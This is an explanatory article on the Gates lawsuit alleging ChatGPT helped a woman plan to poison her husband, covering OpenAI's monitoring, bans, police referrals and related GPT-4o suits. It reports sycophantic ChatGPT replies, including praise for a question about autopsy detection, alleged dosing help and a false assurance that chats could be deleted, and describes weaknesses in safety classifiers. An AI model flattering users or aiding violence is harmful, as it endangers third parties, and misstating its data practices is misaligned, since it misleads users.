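# OpenAI's response to the Gates lawsuit and the other lawsuits linking ChatGPT to killings

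## What James Gates alleges and what happened to the criminal case

James Gates, a cybersecurity professional in Charlotte, North Carolina, is suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife, Cheryl Gates, plan to poison him over several months in 2025. Charlotte police arrested her in October 2025 on charges that included attempted murder. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence, and she had no criminal charges pending when the lawsuit was reported in November. OpenAI said in a short statement that it had banned her account and given information to the police. The lawsuit, *Gates v. OpenAI*, is before the Superior Court in San Francisco (reported case number CGC-26-641965).

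Most of what the public knows about the chats comes from Gates's complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit. In a complaint, the plaintiff sets out what he believes happened, which legal duties he thinks the defendant broke, and what he wants the court to order. His lawyers write it and choose what to quote. At that stage no judge or jury has tested any of it, and the defendant has yet to give its side. Everything in it is therefore an allegation, including the parts with screenshots. A screenshot can be good evidence that a message exists without showing what anybody did next.

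Gates blames GPT-4o, according to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 as one of the language models that generate ChatGPT's replies. It became notorious for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong or at risk. Altman acknowledged that it could be overly agreeable and could make things worse for people in a fragile psychiatric state, according to Newser's *ChatGPT Now Accused of Aiding a Murder*. OpenAI replaced the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, partly because of the sycophancy, as Fortune (2025) reported. After users protested, OpenAI gave paying customers access again, but it has since retired the model. Tech Justice Law, the advocacy group that brought Gates's suit with co-counsel, alleges on its page for another case, *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings,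 LLC, and Samuel Altman*, that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to mirror users' emotions and keep them talking.

### From work reports to a handwritten note

The couple married in 2015 and have two children, who were nine and six at the time of the arrest. *ChatGPT допоміг жінці планувати вбивство чоловіка*, a summary of Ars Technica's reporting by the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, gives the fullest account of how ChatGPT came into the household. Cheryl Gates, a pediatric occupational therapist, had been at home with the children and went back to work because money was short. Each new patient meant hours of writing reports, and her husband suggested she use ChatGPT for templates. Within a few months she was using it every day, for things like children's activities and garden ideas.

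Gates's case depends a good deal on his wife having first used ChatGPT for work, and he does not allege that she sought it out to plan a crime. He alleges that she came to treat it as a confidant, first on parenting and chores and then on her marriage, and that its replies changed what she believed about him. Money trouble had by then led the couple to talk about divorce, although Gates says he had not hired a lawyer.

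Gates fell ill in July 2025. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill* quotes a passage of the complaint in which he describes heart symptoms, jitters, stabbing stomach pains, and such weakness and confusion that he could not write a coherent text message. He says the worst episode lasted 72 hours and that his six-year-old son filmed him during it. He also says his drinks had begun to taste wrong.

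Sources give different dates for the alleged poisoning. WSOC-TV's *Documents reveal CMS employee’s alleged plot to kill ex-husband* reports that police put the incident at 8 July 2025. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025) quotes the affidavit behind the arrest warrant, in which the husband's evidence concerns two other days, 12 July and 18 August, and 8 July is the start of the period in which his wife allegedly used ChatGPT for research. The complaint alleges several attempts between June and September. These accounts can all be true, since a civil plaintiff may allege more occasions than the police chose to charge. But the differing dates are awkward for a case that depends on whether somebody put something in a drink on a particular day.

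How much Gates drank is also unclear. In an interview on the day of the arrest, he told WSOC-TV that the drink had tasted funny and that he took only a sip. The complaint describes a much more serious event, a 72-hour illness. He may have been talking about a different occasion, and a television summary of an interview is weak evidence of his full account. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably still ask him about it.

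The couple separated in August. WSOC-TV's *Domestic violence expert says CMS employee poisoning case reveals critical warning signs* reports that they then fought over custody of the children and that both parents made claims of domestic violence. In September Gates found a handwritten note, which he attributes to his wife. It listed substances and amounts, with some entries marked "lethal". It also had two reminders at the top, to clear all conversations and to log out of ChatGPT. He took the note to the police.

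The police report is numbered 20250901-1614-03, and the first eight digits look like a date, 1 September 2025. If police opened the file that day, it had been open for four weeks by 29 September, when the period of ChatGPT use covered in the affidavit ends. Police also accused Cheryl Gates of putting a tracking device on her husband's car on 28 September.

### The police investigation and the charges

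Detectives searched the home and went through digital records. They wrote in the warrant papers that their evidence came "through email, Chat GPT, Meta messages and Apple records", and that it showed research, purchases and an attempt to carry out a plan. They took medicines and medical and measuring equipment from Cheryl Gates's work space in the house, and found a tracker under her husband's car. They also watched the video the son had made. They noticed a residue in one of Gates's drink containers, bought ten of the same product from a shop, and found no similar residue in any of them.

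Police say they found the equipment, the tracker, the residue and the chat records. They inferred from these that Cheryl Gates "attempted to carry out her plan," and said so in a document whose purpose was to obtain an arrest. A magistrate who issues a warrant hears only one side and needs only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the offense. The comparison with the shop-bought drinks is suggestive, but it shows only that one container was unlike ten others. It doesn't identify the residue or show how it got there.

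An arrest warrant from Mecklenburg County (2025), dated 8 October 2025, charged Cheryl Gates with attempted first-degree murder. On the same day her husband applied for custody of the children. Detectives from the domestic violence unit arrested her two days later. The police release, Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *CMS Employee Charged with Attempted Murder* (2025), gives four charges:

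- attempted murder
- contaminating food or drink to render a person mentally incapacitated or physically helpless
- stalking
- damage to property

A court denied her bond on 13 October and set a hearing for 30 October, according to Court TV's *School therapist accused of poisoning husband’s energy drink* (2025). Her lawyer, who was still familiarizing himself with the case, asked the public to keep an open mind.

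Cheryl Gates was charged in October 2025, a year before her husband, James Gates, filed his lawsuit in the autumn of 2026, and prosecutors had dropped the case by the time he sued. 24 Канал wrongly reports that a grand jury, the panel that decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, charged her in October, about a week after he filed the lawsuit. That order would mean she had just been indicted and was still being prosecuted, which the warrant and the police release rule out.

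### Why prosecutors dropped the case

State court filings in Charlotte cite insufficient evidence as the reason for dismissal, Daily Pioneer reported. The Mecklenburg County District Attorney's Office declined to comment. 102.5 The Lake's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026), a radio station's summary of national coverage, gives more detailed reasons: prosecutors could not prove an "overt act," and the case lacked preserved physical evidence and medical documentation. The station labels the article as AI-assisted, so its exact wording may not be reliable, but the reasons fit well with what police had recorded six months earlier.

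To prove an attempted crime, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended the crime and took a step toward it that went beyond preparation, known as an overt act. Research, a written list and a purchase will usually count as preparation, however alarming they look together. Putting something harmful in another person's drink would be an overt act. Prosecutors here would have needed to prove that this happened, that Cheryl Gates did it and, for attempted murder, that she meant to kill. The charge of contaminating a drink also required proof that the drink was contaminated.

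A blood test during one of the episodes might have shown what, if anything, was in Gates's body, but according to the affidavit, he was not hospitalized and did not seek medical treatment. By the time he found the note in September, about two months had passed since the July illness. The remaining evidence was his own description, a child's video of him sick, and a residue, none of which establishes a cause.

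The strongest evidence in the criminal case was of planning, and much of it came from ChatGPT records. The evidence that anyone had carried out a plan was much weaker. In most cases of this kind, by contrast, nobody doubts the violence, and the argument is about the chatbot's part in it.

Cheryl Gates is still presumed innocent after the dismissal. It is neither an acquittal nor an official finding that the poisoning took place and was merely hard to prove, though some readers of the lawsuit may take it as the latter. Reports of the dismissal mention the attempted-murder and contamination charges but not how the stalking and property charges ended. 102.5 The Lake found nothing pending against her in November 2026.

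### What the chat logs are said to show

Gates got the logs of her ChatGPT conversations through the police investigation and filed screenshots with his complaint. He alleges that the conversations moved through several stages, and much of his argument depends on the order of those stages.

Gates alleges that ChatGPT's replies first validated Cheryl Gates's frustrations with her marriage, then confirmed her fears. The complaint describes ChatGPT as "an echo chamber and amplifier" for her belief that her husband was spying on her and meant to leave her and the children with nothing. Gates also alleges that the replies gave her new reasons to fear her husband and portrayed him as controlling and aggressive.

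Then she asked about poisons and presented the questions as self-protection, saying her husband might try to poison her and she wanted to know what to look for. The subject came up in at least 25 exchanges, according to the complaint. When she asked whether a certain poison would show up in an autopsy, ChatGPT's answer began, "This is a critical question — and you're asking it for exactly the right reason."

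Gates alleges that she finally turned to planning, asking ChatGPT for calculations for an adult of a stated weight, presumably his. He alleges that ChatGPT answered with operational detail, pointed her to shops in Charlotte, and told her that she could permanently delete the chats. According to the complaint, that last assurance misdescribed how OpenAI stores data. The police did obtain records of her ChatGPT use.

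The autopsy reply is the most telling passage made public, because it is a direct quotation and the problem is clear without the lawyers' explanation. Someone who fears being poisoned has good reason to ask about symptoms and where to get help. Asking what an autopsy would reveal is stranger, though a frightened person might conceivably do it. The reply assumed her motive was innocent and praised her for it, though the model had no way of knowing what her motive was. That looks like sycophancy, and it supports Gates's claim that the chatbot failed to notice, or at least failed to act on, a change in what she was asking.

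The quoted messages are not enough to support other claims in the complaint. Gates alleges that ChatGPT "encouraged, planned and helped to execute and conceal" an attempt on his life. "Execute" implies that there was an attempt, which prosecutors concluded they could not prove. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarizes the suit as alleging that ChatGPT fueled delusions and then crafted a "personalized plan" for murder. Whether the answers amount to a plan, and whose plan it was, depends on what she asked for, what the model volunteered, and whether it ever refused or referred her elsewhere. Selected screenshots cannot settle those questions, though the full logs might.

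The word "delusions" also needs care. Gates's lawyers treat his wife's fears as baseless and point out that he has no criminal record or documented history of mental illness. But a lack of records is weak evidence about what happens in a marriage, and both spouses alleged domestic violence in the custody dispute. If her fears were unfounded, Gates can argue that ChatGPT helped to build them. If she had some reason to be afraid, replies that took her fear seriously are easier to defend, at least until the questions turned to planning. The operational answers he alleges would be hard to defend in either case.

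It is also unclear which model wrote the replies. The suit blames GPT-4o, but the affidavit covers 8 July to 29 September 2025, and OpenAI switched to GPT-5 in August. The July conversations would fit GPT-4o, while later ones could have come from GPT-5 unless Cheryl Gates was a paying customer who kept using the old model. The account records should show which model she used. This matters because a design-defect claim concerns a particular product, and a reply from GPT-5 would be little evidence of faults in GPT-4o.

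### The lawsuit and what it asks for

Gates sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists *Gates v. OpenAI* among four suits that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed in San Francisco that day, and links to the complaint. Daily Pioneer and Hindustan Times both say he sued on a Thursday, which for Daily Pioneer's article of 7 November means 5 November. That can't be the original filing date, because Bernard and Hendrix's article came out on 18 October. The later date probably reflects when the national press picked up the case.

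The complaint contains nine causes of action, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). A cause of action is a separate legal ground for holding the defendant responsible, and a plaintiff needs only one of them to succeed. Another suit from the same lawyers' group gives a fair idea of the type. The caption of Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) has seven:

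- strict product liability for a defective design, where the maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it took care
- strict product liability for failure to warn
- negligence in design, where the plaintiff must show that the maker was careless
- negligence in failing to warn
- negligence based on California's business code
- violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices
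- negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on the job of protecting others and does it carelessly

Gates makes nine claims, two more than Lines, and they may differ from those listed here in other ways. The facts he alleges would support most of the claims on the list. His allegation that an agreeable chatbot kept answering as the questions grew darker is a complaint about design, and the alleged assurance about deleted chats could support a claim of deception. He also names Altman personally, alleging that the chief executive put profit ahead of safety and loosened the limits on what ChatGPT would say about illegal substances.

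The failed prosecution does not bar Gates's lawsuit. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff has to show only that his version is more likely than not. OpenAI was also not a party to the criminal case, and its responsibility was never at issue there. Still, the missing evidence will also be a problem for Gates in San Francisco. To recover for a physical injury, he must show that he suffered one and what caused it, and he has no more medical records than the prosecutors had. His claim for the harm caused by learning what was in the note and the chats is stronger, because it does not depend on proving what was in a drink. The complaint lists post-traumatic stress disorder, insomnia and emotional exhaustion, along with damage to his finances and reputation.

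James Gates seeks compensation, in an unspecified amount, and punitive damages, which a court awards to punish especially bad conduct. He also wants an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something, and "algorithmic disgorgement", which is an order to destroy a model, or the data behind it, because the company built it through unlawful conduct. OpenAI has already retired GPT-4o, so it is unclear what such an order would cover. It might cover stored copies of the model, or later models that OpenAI built with the same data. OpenAI would surely fight hard to keep the later models out of it.

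The request with the widest consequences is for an order that OpenAI detect and interrupt conversations in which users plan violence against identifiable people. Limiting the order to identifiable people would, at least in principle, separate a user with a real spouse in mind from a novelist or a student of toxicology. But the Gates chats, as he describes them, show how hard the sorting would be in practice. No early message announced a plan, and the questions about poison came with a protective reason. A filter that judged each message by itself could have passed many of them. Gates says the drift over at least 25 exchanges should have raised the alarm, so a system that met his demand would have to follow a user's conversations over weeks and judge where they were heading. That would mean closer surveillance of everybody, including people who really are afraid of a spouse and have nobody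 else to ask.

Interrupting a conversation also would not have warned Gates that he was in danger. The order he seeks, as reported, would make ChatGPT stop helping but would not require OpenAI to alert the person at risk or the police.

The lawsuit has just begun. Tech Justice Law expects it to join Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431), which brings many of the ChatGPT injury suits in California's state courts before one court in San Francisco.

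## OpenAI's statement, the account ban and reports to police

OpenAI has said very little in public about the Gates case. When the national press picked up the lawsuit in early November 2026, a spokesperson called safety a top priority and said, "We banned this user and have provided information to law enforcement." The spokesperson said the company provided the information "as part of their investigation into this case." The Sacramento radio station V101.1 reported that OpenAI also mentioned expanded crisis resources and more robust safety features in ChatGPT.

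Nobody outside OpenAI can test a claim that safety is a priority. The company gave no dates for the new features, so it isn't clear whether any of them existed in the summer of 2025. Crisis resources, such as hotline numbers, are mostly meant for users in distress, so they would have done little for James Gates, who wasn't the person using ChatGPT.

The claim that OpenAI banned the account is more definite, and the company's records will show when it did so, but the spokesperson gave no date. The affidavit behind the arrest warrant covers ChatGPT use up to 29 September 2025, so a ban in July or August looks unlikely unless Cheryl Gates had a second account. OpenAI may have closed the account around the time of her arrest in October, or only after her husband sued a year later. A company's decision to ban someone under its own rules is not evidence that she committed a crime, and OpenAI didn't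 say which rule it thought she had broken.

The phrase "their investigation" matters more, because it implies that the police were already investigating when OpenAI handed over the information. That fits a company answering a police request better than one contacting the police on its own initiative. The order of events also suggests a request, since Gates took the handwritten note to the police and detectives then found the ChatGPT use in digital records. And if OpenAI had found the chats first and alerted the police, it would have had good reason to say so in November. Still, this is a lot to infer from one sentence, which would also be true if OpenAI had flagged the account before any detective asked.

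If OpenAI noticed the chats at the time, it will have to explain why Gates learned of them from a piece of paper. If it didn't, at least 25 exchanges about poison, by the complaint's count, passed without anyone at the company acting on them. Whether the law required OpenAI to warn him is a separate dispute.

OpenAI also neither conceded nor denied anything Gates alleges. It was more direct when the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued; its spokesperson Drew Pusateri denied wrongdoing, Fortune (2026) reported. Another woman, suing under the name Jane Doe, says that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a former partner who stalked her. OpenAI responded that "with current information" it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. That phrase suggests the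 company acted on something it had recently learned, while the Gates statement gives no such indication. The lack of a denial in the Gates case probably means little, because OpenAI's lawyers will answer the complaint in court and a spokesperson gains nothing by arguing about somebody's marriage in the press.

### How OpenAI looks for violent users

OpenAI gave a fairly full account of its process in a policy statement, *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026). The first safeguard is training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. ChatGPT should still answer neutral questions about history, the news or prevention, but leave out operational detail.

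Other software then checks what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as harmless or threatening. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material. When the software flags an account or conversation, trained staff review it along with the surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review, or ban the user. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further, rate the risk against structured criteria and decide whether to notify the police. Most enforcement, including most bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user.

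In this system, reviewers depend on the software to flag the right conversations. OpenAI had already admitted to weaknesses in its software in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post of 26 August 2025. Classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was, so content that OpenAI meant to block got through. Safety training could also weaken in long exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentioned suicide, then give an answer that broke the rules many messages later. OpenAI was still researching how to keep the model's behavior consistent across chats.

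OpenAI published that post in the middle of the weeks whose chats the police later examined. The failure it describes closely matches the one Gates alleges, but he can't simply apply it to his case. OpenAI's example was about suicide, where the user says outright what is wrong, and it concerned ChatGPT's replies. It doesn't show how well the programs that flag dangerous accounts were working.

By April 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had become better at recognizing when a pattern across several conversations suggests something worse, even though a single message can seem harmless. The company published no test results with that claim. The Gates chats, as he describes them, would be a good test of it.

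Staffing may be another weak point. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. If that is right, better detection would be of limited help, because the same few people would have to review every extra flag.

### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI already had a threshold for police referrals in June 2025, a month before the first chats in the Gates affidavit. The evidence is a letter that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge by someone who had lost a ChatGPT account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). She explained that OpenAI's staff had considered telling the police about that account but decided against it because they saw no "credible and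 imminent planning."

Many users first learned that OpenAI might go to the police from its August 2025 post. OpenAI wrote that staff "may" refer a case if they found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others," so they did not have to refer every case that met this test. The company said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

The company then loosened the test. According to O'Leary, OpenAI had worked with experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement to redraw its criteria "several months" before her letter. Reviewers no longer needed a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before they could identify a risk of imminent violence. She said that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer to police the account it had banned in June 2025. This is the clearest evidence that the change was real, since the same chats would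 now lead to a different decision. However, OpenAI made that judgment knowing the user had since killed people, which made it easier to say it would report the account.

O'Leary gave no exact date for the change, but "several months" before February 2026 most naturally means the autumn of 2025. The older, stricter test therefore probably applied for most or all of the period from 8 July to 29 September. By April 2026 OpenAI had also dropped the word "may" and wrote that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." That is a firmer promise, although OpenAI's staff still decide what counts as imminent and credible.

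The Gates chats probably would not have met the 2025 test, even if a reviewer had read all of them. As Gates describes them, they contained a possible target and a possible means, but the published extracts give no time for an attack. They also contained an innocent explanation, that she feared her husband might poison her. The word "imminent" fits a man who writes that he is driving to a school with a gun, but it fits an alleged poisoning badly because such a plan need not look urgent on any particular day. The 2026 criteria handle this better, since a reviewer can now refer a case without a stated time. But the reviewer would still have to decide whether the wife was frightened or dangerous, and might well get it wrong.

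The latest changes came on 30 October 2026. OpenAI announced that it had "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It also announced new limits on ChatGPT, which it planned to start rolling out within weeks:

- ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever the user's age or reason for asking.
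- If a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that the user could misuse.
- OpenAI is working to apply the same caution to anyone its systems take to be under 18, even without warning signs.
- ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026).

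The change most relevant to Gates's allegations is making ChatGPT more cautious based on a user's recent chats. In principle, a question about marriage on Monday could then affect the answer to a question about poison on Thursday. Together with the power to end chats, this change also provides part of what Gates wants the court to order, but OpenAI can weaken a voluntary measure whenever it likes. The measures also depend on signs of violence, and a user who presents herself as the potential victim may not show any.

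### What a ban can and cannot do

A ban stops a user from getting further answers through the banned account. Under OpenAI's April 2026 policy, the company may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. The spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had banned "this user" might mean that it took all these steps or only that it disabled one account.

The wider version failed in the Tumbler Ridge case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, yet the perpetrator had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the perpetrator's name became public. To stop a determined person, the company has to connect two accounts that may share no name, email address or payment card. Even perfect detection would not stop a banned user from switching to a competitor's chatbot.

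A ban also doesn't take back anything ChatGPT has already written. If Gates is right that his wife received calculations and the names of local shops, she could have copied them out long before OpenAI closed the account. And once a banned user moves elsewhere, OpenAI can no longer see whether they are becoming more dangerous. A ban without a police referral is therefore an odd response to someone the company really believes is planning violence, because it protects the company from further involvement but does very little for the potential victim.

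A ban also leaves the person in danger uninformed. Jane Doe, the woman who sued over her former partner's chats, asked a court for a temporary restraining order requiring OpenAI to block the man's account, prevent him from opening new ones, notify her if he tried to get back in, and preserve his complete chat logs, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*. Her lawyers say OpenAI agreed to suspend the account and declined the rest, AIChief reported. AIChief is a weak source, and this is only one side's account of the negotiation. Still, her requests show what a person in danger would want in addition to a ban, including being told if the banned user tries to return.

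In April 2026 OpenAI said that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it could alert if the user seemed to need support. The feature is for the user's own welfare and isn't designed to reach a person the user is angry with or afraid of.

### What happens to deleted chats

Gates alleges that ChatGPT falsely told his wife she could permanently delete her conversations. He is probably right that she could not, because of a court order in an unrelated case. In the spring of 2025, a federal judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright suit that The New York Times had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. TechRadar's *New judge’s ruling makes OpenAI keeping a record of all your ChatGPT* reported that Wang rejected one user's petition against the order.

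OpenAI opposed the order in a brief of 23 May 2025, calling the demand an "unprecedented" privacy violation that would set a dangerous precedent, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also opposed the order, arguing that it went far beyond what the copyright case needed and disregarded the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. Tech Policy Lab's *ChatGPT court order raises important questions, Co-Director says* (2025) reports that OpenAI still could not honor deletion requests for personal accounts in late August. If Cheryl Gates had a personal account and deleted a chat that July or August, OpenAI would have had to keep a copy.

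ChatGPT could have got this wrong without anyone at OpenAI meaning to mislead her. OpenAI had let users delete their conversations for years, and a language model learns from text written before its training ended. A model that had learned about the old practice would keep describing it after a judge had suspended it, unless OpenAI corrected the answer. This explanation is conjecture, because neither the full exchange nor its date is public. Gates's lawyers can reply that a company shouldn't let its product give confident, outdated answers about the company's data practices.

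The alleged error may have helped Gates, because his case, like the police investigation before it, depends heavily on ChatGPT records. If deletion had worked as ChatGPT allegedly described, and she had used it, he might have had fewer logs to file with his complaint. Nothing reported so far shows whether she deleted any. To succeed on this point, Gates would presumably have to argue that the promise of deletion made her feel safe to keep asking.

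### Earlier warnings against privacy

If OpenAI had contacted the police in July 2025, Gates might have had the blood test that the prosecutors' case later lacked. A clean result might also have helped Cheryl Gates by ending the matter before her arrest. The best argument for early reporting in a case like this is that evidence of a suspected poisoning disappears within days, and both the possible victim and the possible suspect have an interest in somebody collecting it.

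Users objected as soon as they learned of the practice. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, described people as "incensed" by the August 2025 post, which mentioned the police well into a long text on mental health. Critics warned that armed police often make a mental health crisis worse, and Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* notes that police killed a man in such a crisis earlier that year. It doesn't say that OpenAI had reported him, so his death is evidence about police encounters in general. Critics also worried about swatting, in which somebody makes a false report to send armed officers to an innocent person's home. Someone with access to another person's account could perhaps do this by typing threats into ChatGPT. Storyboard18 also saw a conflict between the practice and Altman's public remarks about how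 private ChatGPT should feel.

The German technology outlet heise online asked OpenAI whether it scanned every conversation, including those of paying customers, and had received no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. It also wondered whether OpenAI would call the police near the user or those near its own offices. To call the police near the user, OpenAI has to know where the user is. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised Canada direct points of contact with Canadian police, which partly answers the question for that country.

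A report to police could also endanger a woman who asks ChatGPT about signs of poisoning because she fears her husband will poison her. If OpenAI mistakes her for the poisoner and police come to the house, her husband learns what she has been asking, and she may be in more danger. OpenAI cannot easily tell her from a woman who plans to poison her husband, since both might start with the same questions.

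OpenAI has released a count of its referrals to police without a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many involved a real threat and how many were false alarms about, for example, a novelist. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, also noted that OpenAI gave no baseline. Two hundred in a quarter is a little more than two a day, but it could be a large increase on the year before or no increase at all.

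EFF put ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 at more than a billion messages a day. If a filter wrongly flagged just one harmless message in a million, it would flag about a thousand a day, or about 92,000 in a quarter. Human reviewers would have to reject nearly every flag to end up with some 200 referrals. OpenAI could reduce their workload by making the filter less sensitive, but the filter would then miss more of the people OpenAI is looking for. This error rate is hypothetical, and OpenAI's real one could be far better or worse. Either way, a small increase in sensitivity would mean many more private conversations read by strangers.

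Two OpenAI users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that people at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent and that OpenAI misled users about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. These plaintiffs say OpenAI reads too much, while others, including Gates, say it failed to act on what it could have read. A court could in theory agree with both groups if OpenAI reads many conversations but acts on few of them.

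Other companies have the same problem. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks. In one, a user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa complains that Anthropic had published no threshold for either report. OpenAI has at least published one, though the words "imminent" and "credible" are vague.

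OpenAI has promised more information in a Community Safety Report, which Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, expects in 2027. Another total of referrals would be of little use. It would help more to know how many referrals the police acted on, how many turned out to concern harmless people, and how many bans OpenAI reversed on appeal. It would also help to know how often OpenAI learned of a violent user from the police, as it may have with Cheryl Gates's account, when its own systems should have found the chats first.

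## Tech Justice Law's lawsuits over GPT-4o

Tech Justice Law, which represents James Gates, had been suing chatbot companies for two years when he filed his complaint. The litigation and advocacy organization, founded and directed by Meetali Jain, represents people who blame technology products for harm to themselves or their families. Most of its ChatGPT clients had a breakdown while using the chatbot or lost a relative who had used it. They argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to win users' trust and keep them talking, and that this design was dangerous. Gates wants a court to extend that theory to a man who wasn't the one using the chatbot.

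### How the litigation grew

Before suing OpenAI, Tech Justice Law sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. It filed that suit in October 2024 with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle law firm that started out suing social media companies. Both groups apply product liability law to software. Tech Justice Law drew on the Character.AI litigation to prepare a first suit against OpenAI, according to the petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, filed that suit in August 2025. Tech Justice Law has since left the case to its former co-counsel, the law firm Edelson.

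On 6 November 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Lanier Law Firm joined them in one of the suits. Four of the seven users had died. The others had suffered harms that included involuntary commitment, damaged reputations and debt, according to Tech Justice Law Project, as the group then called itself.

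More suits followed in 2026, and the group filed four on 14 October. The Social Media Victims Law Center is co-counsel in one of those, *Habib*, and the trial firm McKool Smith in two others, *Hill* and *Works*, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). The fourth is *Gates*. Bernard and Hendrix put the number of earlier complaints at a dozen, which would make sixteen in all, though "a dozen" may be a round number. Fourteen are identifiable by name:

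| Alleged harm | Lawsuits |
|---|---|
| Suicide | *Shamblin*, *Fox*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Carrier*, *Habib* |
| Psychosis or delusions in a user who survived | *Madden*, *Brooks*, *Irwin*, *Hill*, *Works* |
| Fatal overdose | *Turner-Scott* |
| Other injury to the user | *Lines* |
| Violence by a user against somebody else | *Gates* |

The *Raine* suit, which the group helped file, would be a seventh suicide case. *Carrier* appears to be the suit by a Canadian mother covered in Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

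The categories are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. In their petition, the lawyers attributed "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight users it covered, including the two teenagers who died. Each of them may have had the disorder, but the entries repeat nearly the same wording, and the one for Hannah Madden, who is alive, lists a wrongful-death claim. The labels are therefore not reliable as diagnoses.

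Lawsuits over ChatGPT also allege other kinds of harm. A disabled man with bipolar disorder alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). A Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, for a delay in treatment that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In a case like his, the main problem may be that the medical advice was wrong.

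### The features the plaintiffs blame

California law offers two ways to prove that a design is defective. A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Most users like a friendly chatbot that remembers them, so much of the argument under the second test would be about how many people the design helped and how badly it hurt the others.

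The eight plaintiffs in the petition blamed five features of GPT-4o:

- a human-like manner that conveys empathy
- a memory that keeps personal details from one chat to the next
- sycophancy, which here means mirroring and affirming the user's emotions
- a habit of prolonging the conversation
- availability at any hour

Their lawyers say these features work together. A lonely or worried user finds that the chatbot answers kindly, even at three in the morning, and begins to treat it as a therapist or close friend. Its replies feel personal because it remembers what the user has told it. It agrees with the user, even about things that aren't true, and keeps the conversation going while the user loses touch with friends and family. It also misses signs of danger and moments of doubt that a good friend would act on.

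Round-the-clock availability is the weakest item on the list, because a crisis line is also open all night and no one would call that a defect. It matters only if the other four features make the chatbot harmful to talk to.

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed nearly a thousand people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk to it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The finding fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't show that a human-like manner causes the dependence.

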